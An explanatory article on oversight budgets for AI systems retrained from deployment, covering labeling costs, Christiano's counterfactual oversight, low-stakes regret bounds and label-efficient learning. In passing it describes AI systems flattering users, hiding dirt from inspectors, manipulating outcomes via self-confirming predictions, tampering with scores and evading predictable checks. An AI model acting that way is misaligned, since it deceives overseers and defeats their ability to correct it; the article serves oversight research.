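# Oversight budgets: how many AI deployment episodes to label for retraining

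## What an oversight budget is and what it buys

An oversight budget is the money and expert time that an organization has for checking an AI system's work over a given period. It matters most for systems that keep learning after release, because someone has to decide which past actions the system should repeat. Each check covers one episode, which is a complete interaction or task, such as a support conversation or a change to a piece of software. A model can finish an episode in seconds, but a person may need fifteen minutes or much longer to judge the result. Developers therefore check only some episodes. The labeled fraction is the number of careful labels divided by the number of all episodes in the same period.

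A careful label is a judgment by a person who has taken time to check the episode, possibly with help from AI. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes this as supervision that stays reliable even when models reach and surpass human ability. In the paper's small experiment, people who answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from an error-prone chatbot scored about 10 percentage points above the chatbot alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results.

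### The loop from deployment to retraining

Most deployed models do not learn from their work, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed between releases. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three reasons: each update needs training infrastructure, risks erasing older skills and requires new evaluation and safety tests. Organizations that do update their models run some version of a loop in which they deploy a model, record its episodes, label some of them, retrain on the labels and deploy again.

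*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents such a loop for the chat characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters hold too many conversations for Meta to train on all of them. Software first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety filters, then thins out near-duplicates, then adjusts the mix so that, for example, no single character supplies more than 3% of the sample. Annotators compare pairs of replies, answer questions about quality and rewrite poor replies. After retraining, about 10% of users typically get the new model for a week while another 10% keep the old one. Meta deployed eight versions this way, roughly one a month, between August 2024 and April 2025.

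The annotators' comparisons also train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a judge would rate a reply. It gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73%. The reward model lets developers score far more replies than people could read, but a model trained on those scores can learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. In Meta's twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

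Developers also need labels that they keep out of training, because testing a system on its training data would overstate its performance. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers the same loop for robots, divides one turn into four steps: collect data, add a curated part of it to the training set, train, and accept the new policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions) only after comparing it with the old one on separate evaluation data.

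The retraining delay is the time between an episode and the deployment of a model trained on its label. Airbnb took three months to update its customer-support models from offline annotations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut this to weeks in *Agent-in-the-Loop* by having 40 support agents label suggested replies during their normal work. Delay matters more as use grows. If a system handles 10 million episodes a day, a 30-day delay means 300 million more episodes before a correction takes effect.

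### Why labels should come from deployment

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes two familiar ways that labeling a large dataset only before release can fail. The problem can change, which makes the data less relevant, and the data can contain accidental patterns that do not hold in real use. Agents that carry out long tasks add another difficulty. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance, because these agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions.

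Drift is change over time in the inputs a system receives or in what counts as a good answer. Either can happen without the other. New users may ask new questions whose right answers have not changed, or the right answer to a familiar question may change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which a word that used to express a negative opinion becomes slang for something good.

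*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares small models trained on real chatbot prompts from earlier months with models whose training data ran up to the test month. An AI judge preferred the up-to-date model in about 44% of comparisons and the older one in about 37%, with the rest tied, so drift caused a real but modest loss. The paper's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, comes mostly from models tested on a different user group or region from the one they were trained on. The user-group result is hard to attribute to drift, because by the paper's main measure prompts differed slightly less between groups than between months.

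Meta's records give more direct evidence. A reward model trained on data up to November 18, 2024 agreed with annotators on 61.9% of reply pairs in the December 29 batch, where guessing would give 50%. A version whose training included the December data reached 74.2%. Meta also trained the same chat model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest model and one from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% relative to training on the older ones. The older data probably became stale partly because users talk differently to a different model.

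### Cheap signals and their limits

Deployment also produces feedback that needs no paid judge, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted suggestion or a thank-you. These signals show whether the user was pleased, but users can be pleased with work that failed. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small language models every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In one test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their task. The judge, a separate model, read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. In a shopping test where users did know the outcome, the share of failures among the attempts used to retrain a model strongly predicted how poorly the model performed in the end (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs).

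Something similar happened with a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because test scores and user reactions were good. It began withdrawing the update within days.

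Even an accurate click gives little information about what went wrong. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) analyzes 1,224 ratings that NVIDIA collected for an internal chatbot, 495 of them negative. It traces 26 of the negative ratings to questions sent to the wrong part of the system and an estimated 16 to bad rephrasing. The rest, more than 90% of the negative ratings, fell into a category called "other".

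### What careful labels cost

The daily bill for careful labels is a product of four numbers:

daily cost = episodes × labeled fraction × hours per label × hourly wage

In an invented example with round figures, a system handles 10 million episodes a day and its developer labels 1% of them. Each label takes 15 minutes, and reviewers earn $80 an hour. The 100,000 daily labels would take 25,000 hours and cost $2 million, which means 3,125 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Actual wages and usage vary widely, but the cost is proportional to each factor, so labeling 0.1% instead of 1% would cut it to $200,000 a day.

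The time needed per label is easy to underestimate. Airbnb's agents judged each case in four steps. The median time for each step was between one and two minutes, but the four averages add up to almost 16 minutes. Zhao and colleagues recommend the median as the best guide to effort because a few very long times pull up the average, though a budget has to cover the long cases too. Some of the 16 minutes may be time when an agent had left the form open.

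Sometimes labeling requires no extra human review. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that audits shipping documents in a workflow where human auditors already review every case. The labeled fraction therefore starts at 100%, and the plan is to lower it gradually by letting high-confidence cases skip review.

A more expensive label can also be worth more. Tablan and colleagues tested a model on a set of banking tasks, keeping its weights fixed and giving it a written memory of lessons from past episodes. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times the baseline when the feedback showed only whether each attempt had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when it also included the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

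### Teaching, measuring and catching

Careful labels do three different jobs, and each needs a different number of them.

The most obvious use of labels is to teach the model. No general formula gives the number needed, which depends on the task and on how far the model has to change. Individual labels can be rough, though. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each of a set of reply pairs, then trained reward models on the results. A model trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair agreed with unanimous verdicts 70.96% of the time, compared with 70.86% for a model trained only on unanimous pairs and 66.84% for the untrained baseline. Scattered disagreement like this can average out over many labels, but the thanked failures in Kongsilp's test all pushed in the same direction, so more of them would only have made things worse.

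Measuring how the system behaves requires cleaner labels, but not many of them. When Nie and colleagues graded the same reward models against single opinions instead of unanimous ones, the improvement from training almost disappeared (59.01% before, 60.18% after). If a system fails in 5% of episodes, a random sample of 1,000 accurate labels will usually estimate the failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, whether the system handled 100,000 episodes that day or 10 million. At the invented prices above, the sample costs $20,000.

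Catching rare failures is far more expensive. If one episode in a million goes badly wrong, the same example has ten such failures a day. Reviewers who label a random 1% of episodes will see one every ten days on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need about 3 million labels, which take 30 days and cost $60 million, and they still find the failure only after it has happened.

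To prevent failures, people have to review outputs before anyone acts on them, and the share they review can be large. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from READY, a measure of how much oversight a system needs. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one system needed human review of 39.2% of its work and another needed 29.6%, although their accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points.

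### Choosing which episodes to label

The simplest way to use the budget is to label episodes at random. In active learning, the algorithm instead selects which items people label, usually the ones it classifies with the least confidence. *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates the possible gain with points on a line, where a hidden boundary separates two classes. Finding the boundary takes close to 100 random labels, because most land far from it and reveal little. An active learner selects the middle of the remaining interval each time. Each label halves the interval, so six labels shrink it to 1/64 of its original length. Few real tasks have one clean boundary, and a single wrong label can send this kind of search into the wrong half.

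Choosing which episodes to label also biases measurements made from them, because the labeled episodes no longer resemble the rest. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this bias. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes a version in which the learner gives each item a probability p of being labeled and counts each labeled item 1/p times. Unlabeled items count zero times, so each item counts once on average.

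Suppose a filter marks 1,000 of 10,000 episodes as suspicious. Reviewers label half of the suspicious episodes and find 200 failures among 500. They label a tenth of the other 9,000 and find 9 failures among 900. The raw failure rate is 209 out of 1,400, or 15%, which is much too high because reviewers labeled a larger share of the suspicious episodes. To correct for this, each suspicious failure is counted twice and each ordinary one ten times. That gives an estimated 400 + 90 = 490 failures in 10,000 episodes, or 4.9%.

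Large weights make the estimate more variable, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes. Three more failures among the ordinary episodes, for example, would have added 30 to the total. Weighting also can't correct for episodes that had no chance of selection. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth prove that their estimators are unbiased only if every item has some chance of being labeled. They also found that correcting the bias can be useless or harmful when the labels train a neural network, the type of model behind current AI systems. A developer may therefore want to use the weights for measurement but not for training.

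### Regret

A system that learns on the job makes mistakes while it learns. The standard measure of the resulting loss is regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best comparison policy on the same inputs. If a system makes 500 mistakes in its first 10,000 episodes, and the best fixed policy would have made 300, its regret is 200, or 0.02 per episode. For many learning methods, theorists can prove that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. At that rate, regret after a million episodes would be 2,000, or 0.002 per episode.

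A falling average is good enough in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do serious harm. A support chatbot that gives a few clumsy answers while it adapts probably operates in such a setting, but an agent that can delete a company's only copy of its records does not, because retraining it afterward would not restore the records.

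## Christiano's proposal to consult a person on a tiny random share of decisions

In the example above, labeling 1% of episodes took 3,125 reviewers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme that could work with a thousandth of that share. He described it in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay preserved on Arbital, a website that collected writing on AI alignment. The essay starts from three familiar ways to supervise an autonomous system: let it act alone, have it do only what a person tells it, or have a person watch and step in when necessary. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the system rarely consults anyone but always does what it predicts a person would have told it to do.

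Arbital's copy is undated, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another AI safety researcher, was debating a version of the idea with Christiano by December 31, 2015.

### The coin and the prediction

An automated trader that follows a simple rule, such as buying anything whose price should rise by tomorrow, will sometimes choose an asset that is frozen or illegal to buy. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, but a person who looked at the purchase might notice the problem.

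Under Christiano's scheme, the trader flips a biased coin for each decision, with a 0.001% chance of heads. If it comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives a judgment, possibly long after the trade. Otherwise, nobody reviews the decision. Either way, the trader immediately acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads.

In the earlier example of 10 million episodes a day, the scheme would need about 100 judgments, costing $2,000 instead of $2 million. The developer could spend some of the savings on better judgments. If each one took an eight-hour day, the 100 would cost $64,000. Christiano notes that because the system never waits for an answer, a group could do the judging, or in an extreme case a whole democracy.

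### Why the system must not foresee the coin

Christiano calls the general method counterfactual oversight. People label a random subset of episodes while the system is in use, and the system keeps training on those labels. In the companion essay on training data, Arbital adds that the system must not be able to predict which episodes people will label.

To see why, imagine that reviewers label only weekday episodes. Training would never correct what the system does on weekends, and good weekday scores would not show whether it behaves well then. With an unpredictable coin, no such gap can open. If x is the situation and a is the system's action, then

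P(x, a | labeled) = P(x, a | not labeled)

because the coin is independent of both. Any difference between the two groups is due to chance. The easiest way to meet the condition is to flip the coin after the system has acted, although an earlier flip also works if the result stays hidden.

Christiano concludes that a system that behaves well on its training data must also behave well on the rest. This holds only on average, and only if reviewers score what the system did before it trained on their labels. He considers the strict procedure excessive for most purposes and doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick training examples. The strict procedure matters mainly for reasoning about much more capable systems.

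Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connected Christiano's proposal to the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI whose answers nobody reads in the episodes used for training. Dai restated the proposal as a system that learns to match labels, keeps learning during deployment, and trains on episodes selected at random.

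Hiding those answers prevents self-confirming predictions. If a trusted oracle announces that a share price will fall by evening, investors may sell and make it fall. An oracle that trained on the result would learn to make more such announcements. Dai therefore requires that the system's output have no influence on the label, which a coin alone does not guarantee. In Christiano's version, a label that arrives long after the decision could violate this requirement. For example, if the automated trader's own purchase pushed up the price, a reviewer might approve of the purchase because of that rise.

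Withholding one answer in 100,000 gives up little, but other developers' oracles may still influence the outcome. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* pointed out that if several groups randomize separately, the others' predictions stay public when one group hides its answer. The oracles could then learn from one another how to manipulate.

### Why the probability cannot fall to zero

The Arbital essay gives two reasons to keep consulting people. The first is to keep the overseer in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. This requires very few labels because only the overseer needs the practice, not each machine. One overseer could cover a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a few a month.

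The predictor's need for training data is usually the stronger constraint. A capable predictor can learn much of what it needs from other evidence. For example, it can infer from a request to handle boxes carefully that the person would object to dropping them, without any labeled examples of dropped boxes. A weaker predictor may have to consult its overseer regularly, although many similar systems can share the resulting labels.

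The number of labels needed therefore depends more on the predictor than on how much people use the system. If 100 labels a day are enough, the labeled fraction is 0.001% at 10 million daily episodes and 0.0001% at 100 million. The essay gives no formula for this number, though Christiano published a formal bound for low-stakes settings in 2021.

Christiano also considers a predictor capable enough to work out what a person would say if trained for the job. Such a system might need no overseer. But without labels, its developers would have no direct way to tell if its predictions had gone wrong.

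### Learning when most episodes show no reward

Labels for this kind of system are hard to reuse. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains that one set of labeled photographs can train many image classifiers, but a rating of an answer applies only to that answer. When the system changes, it gives different answers, and its users may respond with questions it has not received before. Developers then need new ratings, sometimes several times while training a single model. The essay suggests, among other things, training a reward model and using unlabeled data.

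Christiano developed the second suggestion in an essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to act in ways that earn more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, draws heavily on the essay. The paper describes an agent that sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance still depends on the reward from all of them.

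An agent that ignores the unlabeled episodes will usually learn very slowly. It can do better by using a reward model's predictions, adjusted for uncertainty, wherever the true reward is missing. Unlabeled episodes also show how the environment responds to the agent's actions. In an Atari game, for instance, a few true rewards might be enough for the agent to discover that it can read its score off the screen.

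The agent can see its reward on a random subset of episodes, or it can choose when to see it. An agent that chooses might learn the scoring rules from a few requests, for example by asking how many points it earned in the frame where an enemy ship exploded. The agent learns more per dollar from labels it chooses, but they lack the guarantee that random selection provides. A developer who wants both benefits could reserve part of the budget for random labels and measure performance only on those.

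*Concrete Problems* proposes a first test on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, with rewards on a random 10% of episodes. Later experiments found that agents can learn from sparse rewards. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Finn, Yu and colleagues gave agents rewards in a limited set of situations and let them practice without rewards elsewhere. The unrewarded practice helped the agents cope with new situations, and the method outperformed training a reward predictor directly. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm with limited human annotations. It performed nearly as well as with true rewards, even though the reward models were imperfect.

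Neither experiment tested random labeling during deployment. Finn and colleagues had rewards only from certain situations, and Konyushkova and colleagues used a fixed set of recorded data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues came closer by collecting human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions during training.

### An example with three kinds of label

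Another of Christiano's follow-ups, on learning from side information, allows for several grades of label, with fewer items getting the labels that take more work. *Concrete Problems* suggests what the grades might be for a robot that cleans offices. A detailed human evaluation is the real standard, the answer to "is the room clean?" is a useful approximation that takes less work, and a check for visible dirt takes even less.

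Suppose a fleet of these robots cleans a million rooms, with the following invented prices:

| Label | Rooms covered | Cost per room | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera check for visible dirt | 1,000,000 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Question to the occupant | 10,000 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Detailed inspection | 100 | $100 | $10,000 |

Inspecting every room would cost $100 million. Instead, the company picks 10,000 rooms at random for the question and then inspects 100 of those, also chosen at random.

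The camera passes 90% of rooms. Occupants say that 85% of these are clean, along with 35% of the rooms that the camera fails. Inspectors approve 90% of the rooms that occupants called clean and 10% of the others. If the camera adds no information once the occupant has answered, the chance that an inspector would approve a room is

- 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78 if the camera passes it
- 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.38 if the camera fails it

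The robots can train on these numbers as rewards for the 990,000 rooms that only the camera checked. Where an occupant answered but no inspector came, the reward is 0.9 or 0.1. For inspected rooms, the reward is the inspector's verdict. The estimated share of properly cleaned rooms is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.38, or 74%, well below the camera's 90%.

*Concrete Problems* argues that rare but reliable evaluations discourage concealment. A robot that hides dirt under a rug may please the occupant, but this makes the occupant's reaction a worse guide to the real reward. The argument depends on inspectors finding the dirt. If robots use the rug in one room out of 10,000, the 100 inspections will almost certainly miss it, and that room will earn 0.78 like any other that passes the camera. Training could then make the trick more common. Once it reaches 5% of rooms, 100 random inspections have a 99%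 chance of finding it. Detecting it that late is acceptable when the harm is a dirty floor, but not if the first case does serious damage.

### Errors that remain

Christiano acknowledges that a system that understands people poorly will make mistakes a human overseer would have caught. He claims as an advantage that these mistakes come from poor judgment rather than from preferences that differ from the overseer's. With a strong predictor, every failure would come either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the overseer would also have made.

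The overseer's own mistakes may matter more as the work gets harder. Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a web summary of an earlier $50,000 grant to Christiano, describes a project to study how to prevent harm from wrong predictions and how people could oversee work too complex for them to understand unaided.

Even a weak predictor might do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. To check this, Christiano suggests recording the circumstances of a decision, letting people deliberate about it at length, and seeing whether the AI or a person better predicts their conclusion.

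In the 2015 debate, Christiano argued that if a system is safe when it really consults a person, a version that predicts the person's answers will also avoid catastrophe unless a prediction is wrong. Yudkowsky largely accepted this but expected the predictions to fail at critical moments. In one example, only the person can see into ten barrels. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI reasonably predicts that the person will say "red" again, but the tenth holds white ones. The error is obvious to the person, but the AI could not have detected it from its earlier data.

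Reasonable predictions can also add up to a bad result. Suppose an overseer would raise some vital point in about one round of instructions out of 100. Predicting that the overseer won't raise it in a given round is right 99% of the time. Over 100 independent rounds, a real overseer would have a 63% chance of raising the point at least once, but it would never come up in a system that always acts on the most likely answer. The system could instead draw each answer at random according to its predicted probability. The point would then come up about as often as it should, but not necessarily at the right time. Christiano thought that most such errors would be harmless, and that avoiding the worst outcomes requires only a crude model of what people want.

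A 0.001% sample also misses many problems. With 100 labels a day, developers can estimate a 5% failure rate to within about four percentage points. But a group of users with 10,000 daily episodes would get an average of only one label every ten days, so the system could treat them badly for weeks before anyone noticed. A failure that occurs once in a million episodes would appear in the sample about once every 27 years.

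Some problems would remain even with far more labels. Dai warns that a system may behave very badly while still adjusting to new conditions. It might also predict that a hostile group will take control of its future labels, and so start giving answers that benefit that group.

Dai first wrote that simple automatic scoring would rule out tampering with the scores, but began to doubt this after the researcher Alex Turner objected. One model might try to match the correct label while another tries to get a good recorded score by any means. As long as neither can tamper with the scoring, both behave identically, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Christiano replied that the usual training method does not push models toward tampering, and that the remaining risk is a problem of inner alignment, which means making a trained model pursue the goal its training was meant to give it. Dai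 suggested that telling the two models apart might require examining how they work internally.

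## Low-stakes alignment and how few labels it needs

The coin scheme doesn't specify how many labels a system needs. *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) came closer to an answer by narrowing the problem to low-stakes situations, where people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over long periods matters. A long period is one much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The low-stakes condition also rules out an AI system that can corrupt its own training, or seize control of resources, before retraining has changed its behavior.

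Christiano wanted to separate outer alignment, which means finding an objective that rewards the right behavior, from inner alignment, the problem raised in the reply to Dai. Inner alignment is mostly not a concern in a low-stakes setting, because the model can train on unfamiliar situations once they occur.

### The definition

The formal version treats deployment as a sequence of T decisions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
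|---|---|
| x[t] | The input at step t |
| y[t] | The system's output at step t |
| U[t](y) | The expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned model would at every later step |
| ρ | An upper limit on how much U[t] can differ between two possible outputs |
| k | The retraining delay, counted in decisions: data up to step t can influence the decision at step t + k |

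Utility is a numerical measure of how good the results are. An aligned model is one that does what its overseers want. U[t] includes the later effects of a decision. If a support chatbot wrongly refuses a refund and the customer leaves for good, U[t] includes the lost business but not the chatbot's later mistakes.

The goal is for total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by O(ρk√T), meaning at most some constant times ρk√T when T is large. The average shortfall per decision is then at most that constant times ρk/√T, which halves when the number of decisions, T, quadruples.

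### Why retraining makes drift affordable

Christiano's argument starts by splitting the total shortfall into separate losses. Suppose that three aligned decisions would be worth $100. Replacing the first with the model's actual decision lowers the value to $99. Replacing the second changes nothing, and replacing the third lowers it to $97. The shortfall of $3 is the sum of losses of $1, $0 and $2. In general, if y*[t] is the aligned output,

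regret = sum over all t of (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

No single term can exceed ρ, so the model can learn from one decision at a time. It can do this with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed, this method achieves the O(ρk√T) bound.

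The bound holds even when future inputs differ from past ones. When users start asking new kinds of questions, the system may answer badly until retraining corrects it, but each bad answer does at most ρ of harm. A change in the right answers is harder to handle, because there may be no fixed model that does well both before and after it. Christiano expects similar methods to work when the comparison model also changes over time.

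This proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Christiano expects them to behave similarly when compared with the best model that training could find. In 2021, he considered the known experiments broadly consistent with that.

### The delay counts decisions, not days

Because k is a number of decisions, it grows with use even if retraining time stays the same. A service that makes 10 million decisions a day, with a one-day delay and at most $1 at stake in each decision, can lose ρk = $10 million before the first correction. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if this amount is small compared with the total value at stake.

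For a busy service, the bound as written is very loose. Over a year, ρk√T is about $604 billion, but the service makes only 3.65 billion decisions and so cannot lose more than $3.65 billion. If the hidden constant is 1, the service would have to run for about 27,000 years before the bound fell below the largest possible loss.

Grouping decisions gives a tighter result, although Christiano's post does not take this step. Treat all k decisions between two retrainings as one large decision with ρk at stake. There are T/k of these, so for convex losses the bound becomes roughly

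ρk√(T/k) = ρ√(kT)

For the example service, this bound is $191 million a year, or about 5% of the maximum. If experts need an extra week to return their judgments, the delay grows from one day to eight and the bound rises to $540 million. Developers therefore have to weigh the quality of slower, more careful labels against the mistakes the system repeats before those labels arrive.

### A perfect judgment of every decision

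The argument also assumes a perfect objective. Training needs an unbiased estimate of the loss at every step, meaning a careful label, or something equally good, for each decision. Christiano acknowledges nobody can compute the true utilities, partly because some consequences appear only years later. The realistic aim is to do as well as an aligned model would, as judged by the best judgment available at the time.

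*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. AI systems debate whether each of its actions was right, and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. The agent is retrained only every k steps, but the debates cover every action. AI does nearly all of the judging, so the plan avoids the need for extensive human labeling.

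It also allows for error in the judging. Let ε′ be the largest share of mistakes that remains after debate training has succeeded. The regret bound then becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The first term's average contribution shrinks as the system keeps working, but the second term's does not. With a remaining error rate of 1%, the example service would lose up to $36.5 million a year to the second term, and more labels of the same quality would not reduce that loss. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in judgment to average out during training, so they worry about systematic errors, such as accepting a false claim because it appeals to a common human bias.

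### Labeling only some decisions

Suppose people label each decision with probability p, and the system cannot predict which decisions will be labeled. Inverse-probability weighting keeps the training signal correct on average. With p = 1%, about 99 in 100 decisions contribute nothing to the update, and each labeled decision counts 100 times.

The cost is noise. The average squared size of an update rises by a factor of 1/p, because 100² divided by 100 is 100. In the standard analysis of gradient descent, regret grows with the square root of that quantity. This suggests replacing Christiano's ρk√T with a bound near

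ρk√(T/p)

The standard analysis seems to imply that labeling 1% of decisions instead of all of them would make the bound ten times larger, though the post does not discuss partial labeling.

The grouping argument also gives a tighter bound here, about ρ√(T(k + 1/p)), because the noise from separate coin flips partly cancels within a group of k decisions. At p = 0.001%, 1/p is 100,000, which is small next to a delay of 10 million decisions. Cutting the labels from 10 million a day to 100 would raise the yearly bound only from $191 million to $192 million. But the bound allows for inputs that change in the worst possible way every day. When inputs are steadier, delay does less harm, and the main limit is how many labels have arrived.

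### Why the number of labels matters more than the fraction

Researchers had studied that limit long before Christiano's post. In label-efficient prediction, a system chooses among n candidate policies and learns the correct answer only when it asks for a label. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the best possible excess error for a fixed number of labels.

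Imagine a platform with 100 candidate filters for harmful posts and enough money for m labels over T posts. A suitable algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every filter the same weight.
2. For each post, pick a filter at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its decision.
3. With probability m/T, ask a reviewer whether the post was harmful.
4. If the reviewer answers, reduce the weight of every filter that was wrong.

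For losses between 0 and 1, the expected average loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most about

√(2 ln n / m)

The number of posts does not appear in this formula. For an excess of 0.01, or one extra mistake per 100 posts, the platform needs 2 × ln(100) / 0.01², or about 92,000 labels. That is 0.9% of 10 million posts but 0.0009% of 10 billion. At the earlier invented price of $20 per label, the cost is $1.84 million in both cases.

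With 92,000 labels, the best setting for the algorithm cuts a filter's weight by about 1% each time the filter is wrong. A filter that errs one percentage point more often than the best one receives about 920 more cuts and ends with about a ten-thousandth of the best filter's weight.

Greater accuracy is expensive, while more candidates cost little:

| Candidates (n) | Allowed excess loss | Labels needed | Cost at $20 each |
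|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 3,700 | $74,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 92,000 | $1.84 million |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.2 million | $184 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 184,000 | $3.7 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 276,000 | $5.5 million |

These figures assume that m is an average budget. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee twice as large for a related algorithm whose budget is a strict cap. Under that guarantee, keeping the excess to 0.01 would take about 368,000 labels.

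The setup also assumes that one label reveals how every candidate would have done. This holds for the filters, because knowing whether a post was harmful shows which of them were right. But if reviewers rate only the reply a chatbot gave, the number of labels needed rises roughly in proportion to n instead of ln n. The formula also doesn't help much if every possible setting of a large model's weights counts as a candidate, since ln n would then be in the billions.

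However, the guarantee assumes no prior knowledge of which candidate is best. At 100 labels a day, the coin scheme would take two and a half years to reach 92,000, but Christiano's predictor can also learn from other evidence about what people want. A model that can already do most of its job may need far fewer labels than the formula implies.

### A fixed average or a fixed total

The labeled fraction can fall as use grows only if the acceptable loss per decision stays the same. An excess error rate of 0.01 means 100,000 extra mistakes in 10 million decisions and 100 million in 10 billion. A company might accept this increase because its revenue grows at the same rate, but a regulator that cares about the total number of people harmed might not.

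Keeping the total to 100,000 extra mistakes over 10 billion decisions would require an excess of 0.00001 per decision. The formula gives 92 billion labels for that, about nine times the number of decisions. Even with a label for every decision, the standard guarantee for 100 candidates allows about 152,000 extra mistakes.

This also explains an apparent conflict with Christiano's goal, in which total regret grows only with the square root of T. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a 2005 lower bound on the regret of any system with m labels, equal to a constant times T√(ln(n − 1)/m). For regret to grow only with √T, m must grow in proportion to T, so the labeled fraction has to stay roughly constant. No method of choosing labels avoids this in the worst case, but asking mainly when the candidates disagree can save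 many labels in easier cases.

If the goal is only for average regret to approach zero eventually, far fewer labels are enough. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that a labeling rate on the order of (ln T)(ln ln T)²/T suffices over T decisions. Ignoring the constant, that comes to about 125 labels for 10 million decisions and 227 for 10 billion. The fraction of decisions labeled can therefore shrink toward zero as long as the number of labels keeps rising, though the result doesn't guarantee a small loss after so few labels.

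### A model that stays fixed between labels

The filter algorithm can update after each label, but a deployed model usually runs unchanged for some time. *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that handles a continuous stream of inputs and changes only at a limited number of moments. Its first algorithm divides the period into equal intervals, collects one label at a random moment in each, and updates the model for the next interval.

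Because the moment is random, the loss observed then is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the interval, however many decisions the interval contains. Even in a continuous stream, where the labeled fraction is effectively zero, average regret falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of labels. The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order.

The method fails if the stream can react to the labeling. In the paper's counterexample, every interval starts with easy inputs and switches to hard ones as soon as the label has been taken. The system never sees a label for a hard input, so it guesses and gets half of them wrong. The label is taken halfway through the interval on average, so half of all inputs are hard and the system errs on a quarter of the whole stream, however many labels it collects.

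Something similar could happen if a company made one random check a day and its users could tell when the check was over. Flipping a separate coin for each episode avoids this, because one check reveals nothing about the next. Devulapalli and colleagues instead start a new random waiting time after each label and adjust the weight of the observed loss to match, which restores a guarantee of about the same size.

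### How drift multiplies the number

The 92,000 labels identify a policy that is nearly as good as the best fixed one. If the best choice changes, the old labels may point to the wrong candidate. With J stable periods and a known date for each change, the platform can start again every time, and the total becomes

m = J × 2 ln n / (allowed excess)²

Monthly changes would take 1.1 million labels a year, only 0.03% of the 3.65 billion decisions in the earlier example, and cost $22 million. Weekly changes would take 4.8 million labels a year and cost $96 million. If nobody knows when the changes happen, the platform needs additional labels to detect them. User groups that need different policies multiply the number of labels in the same way.

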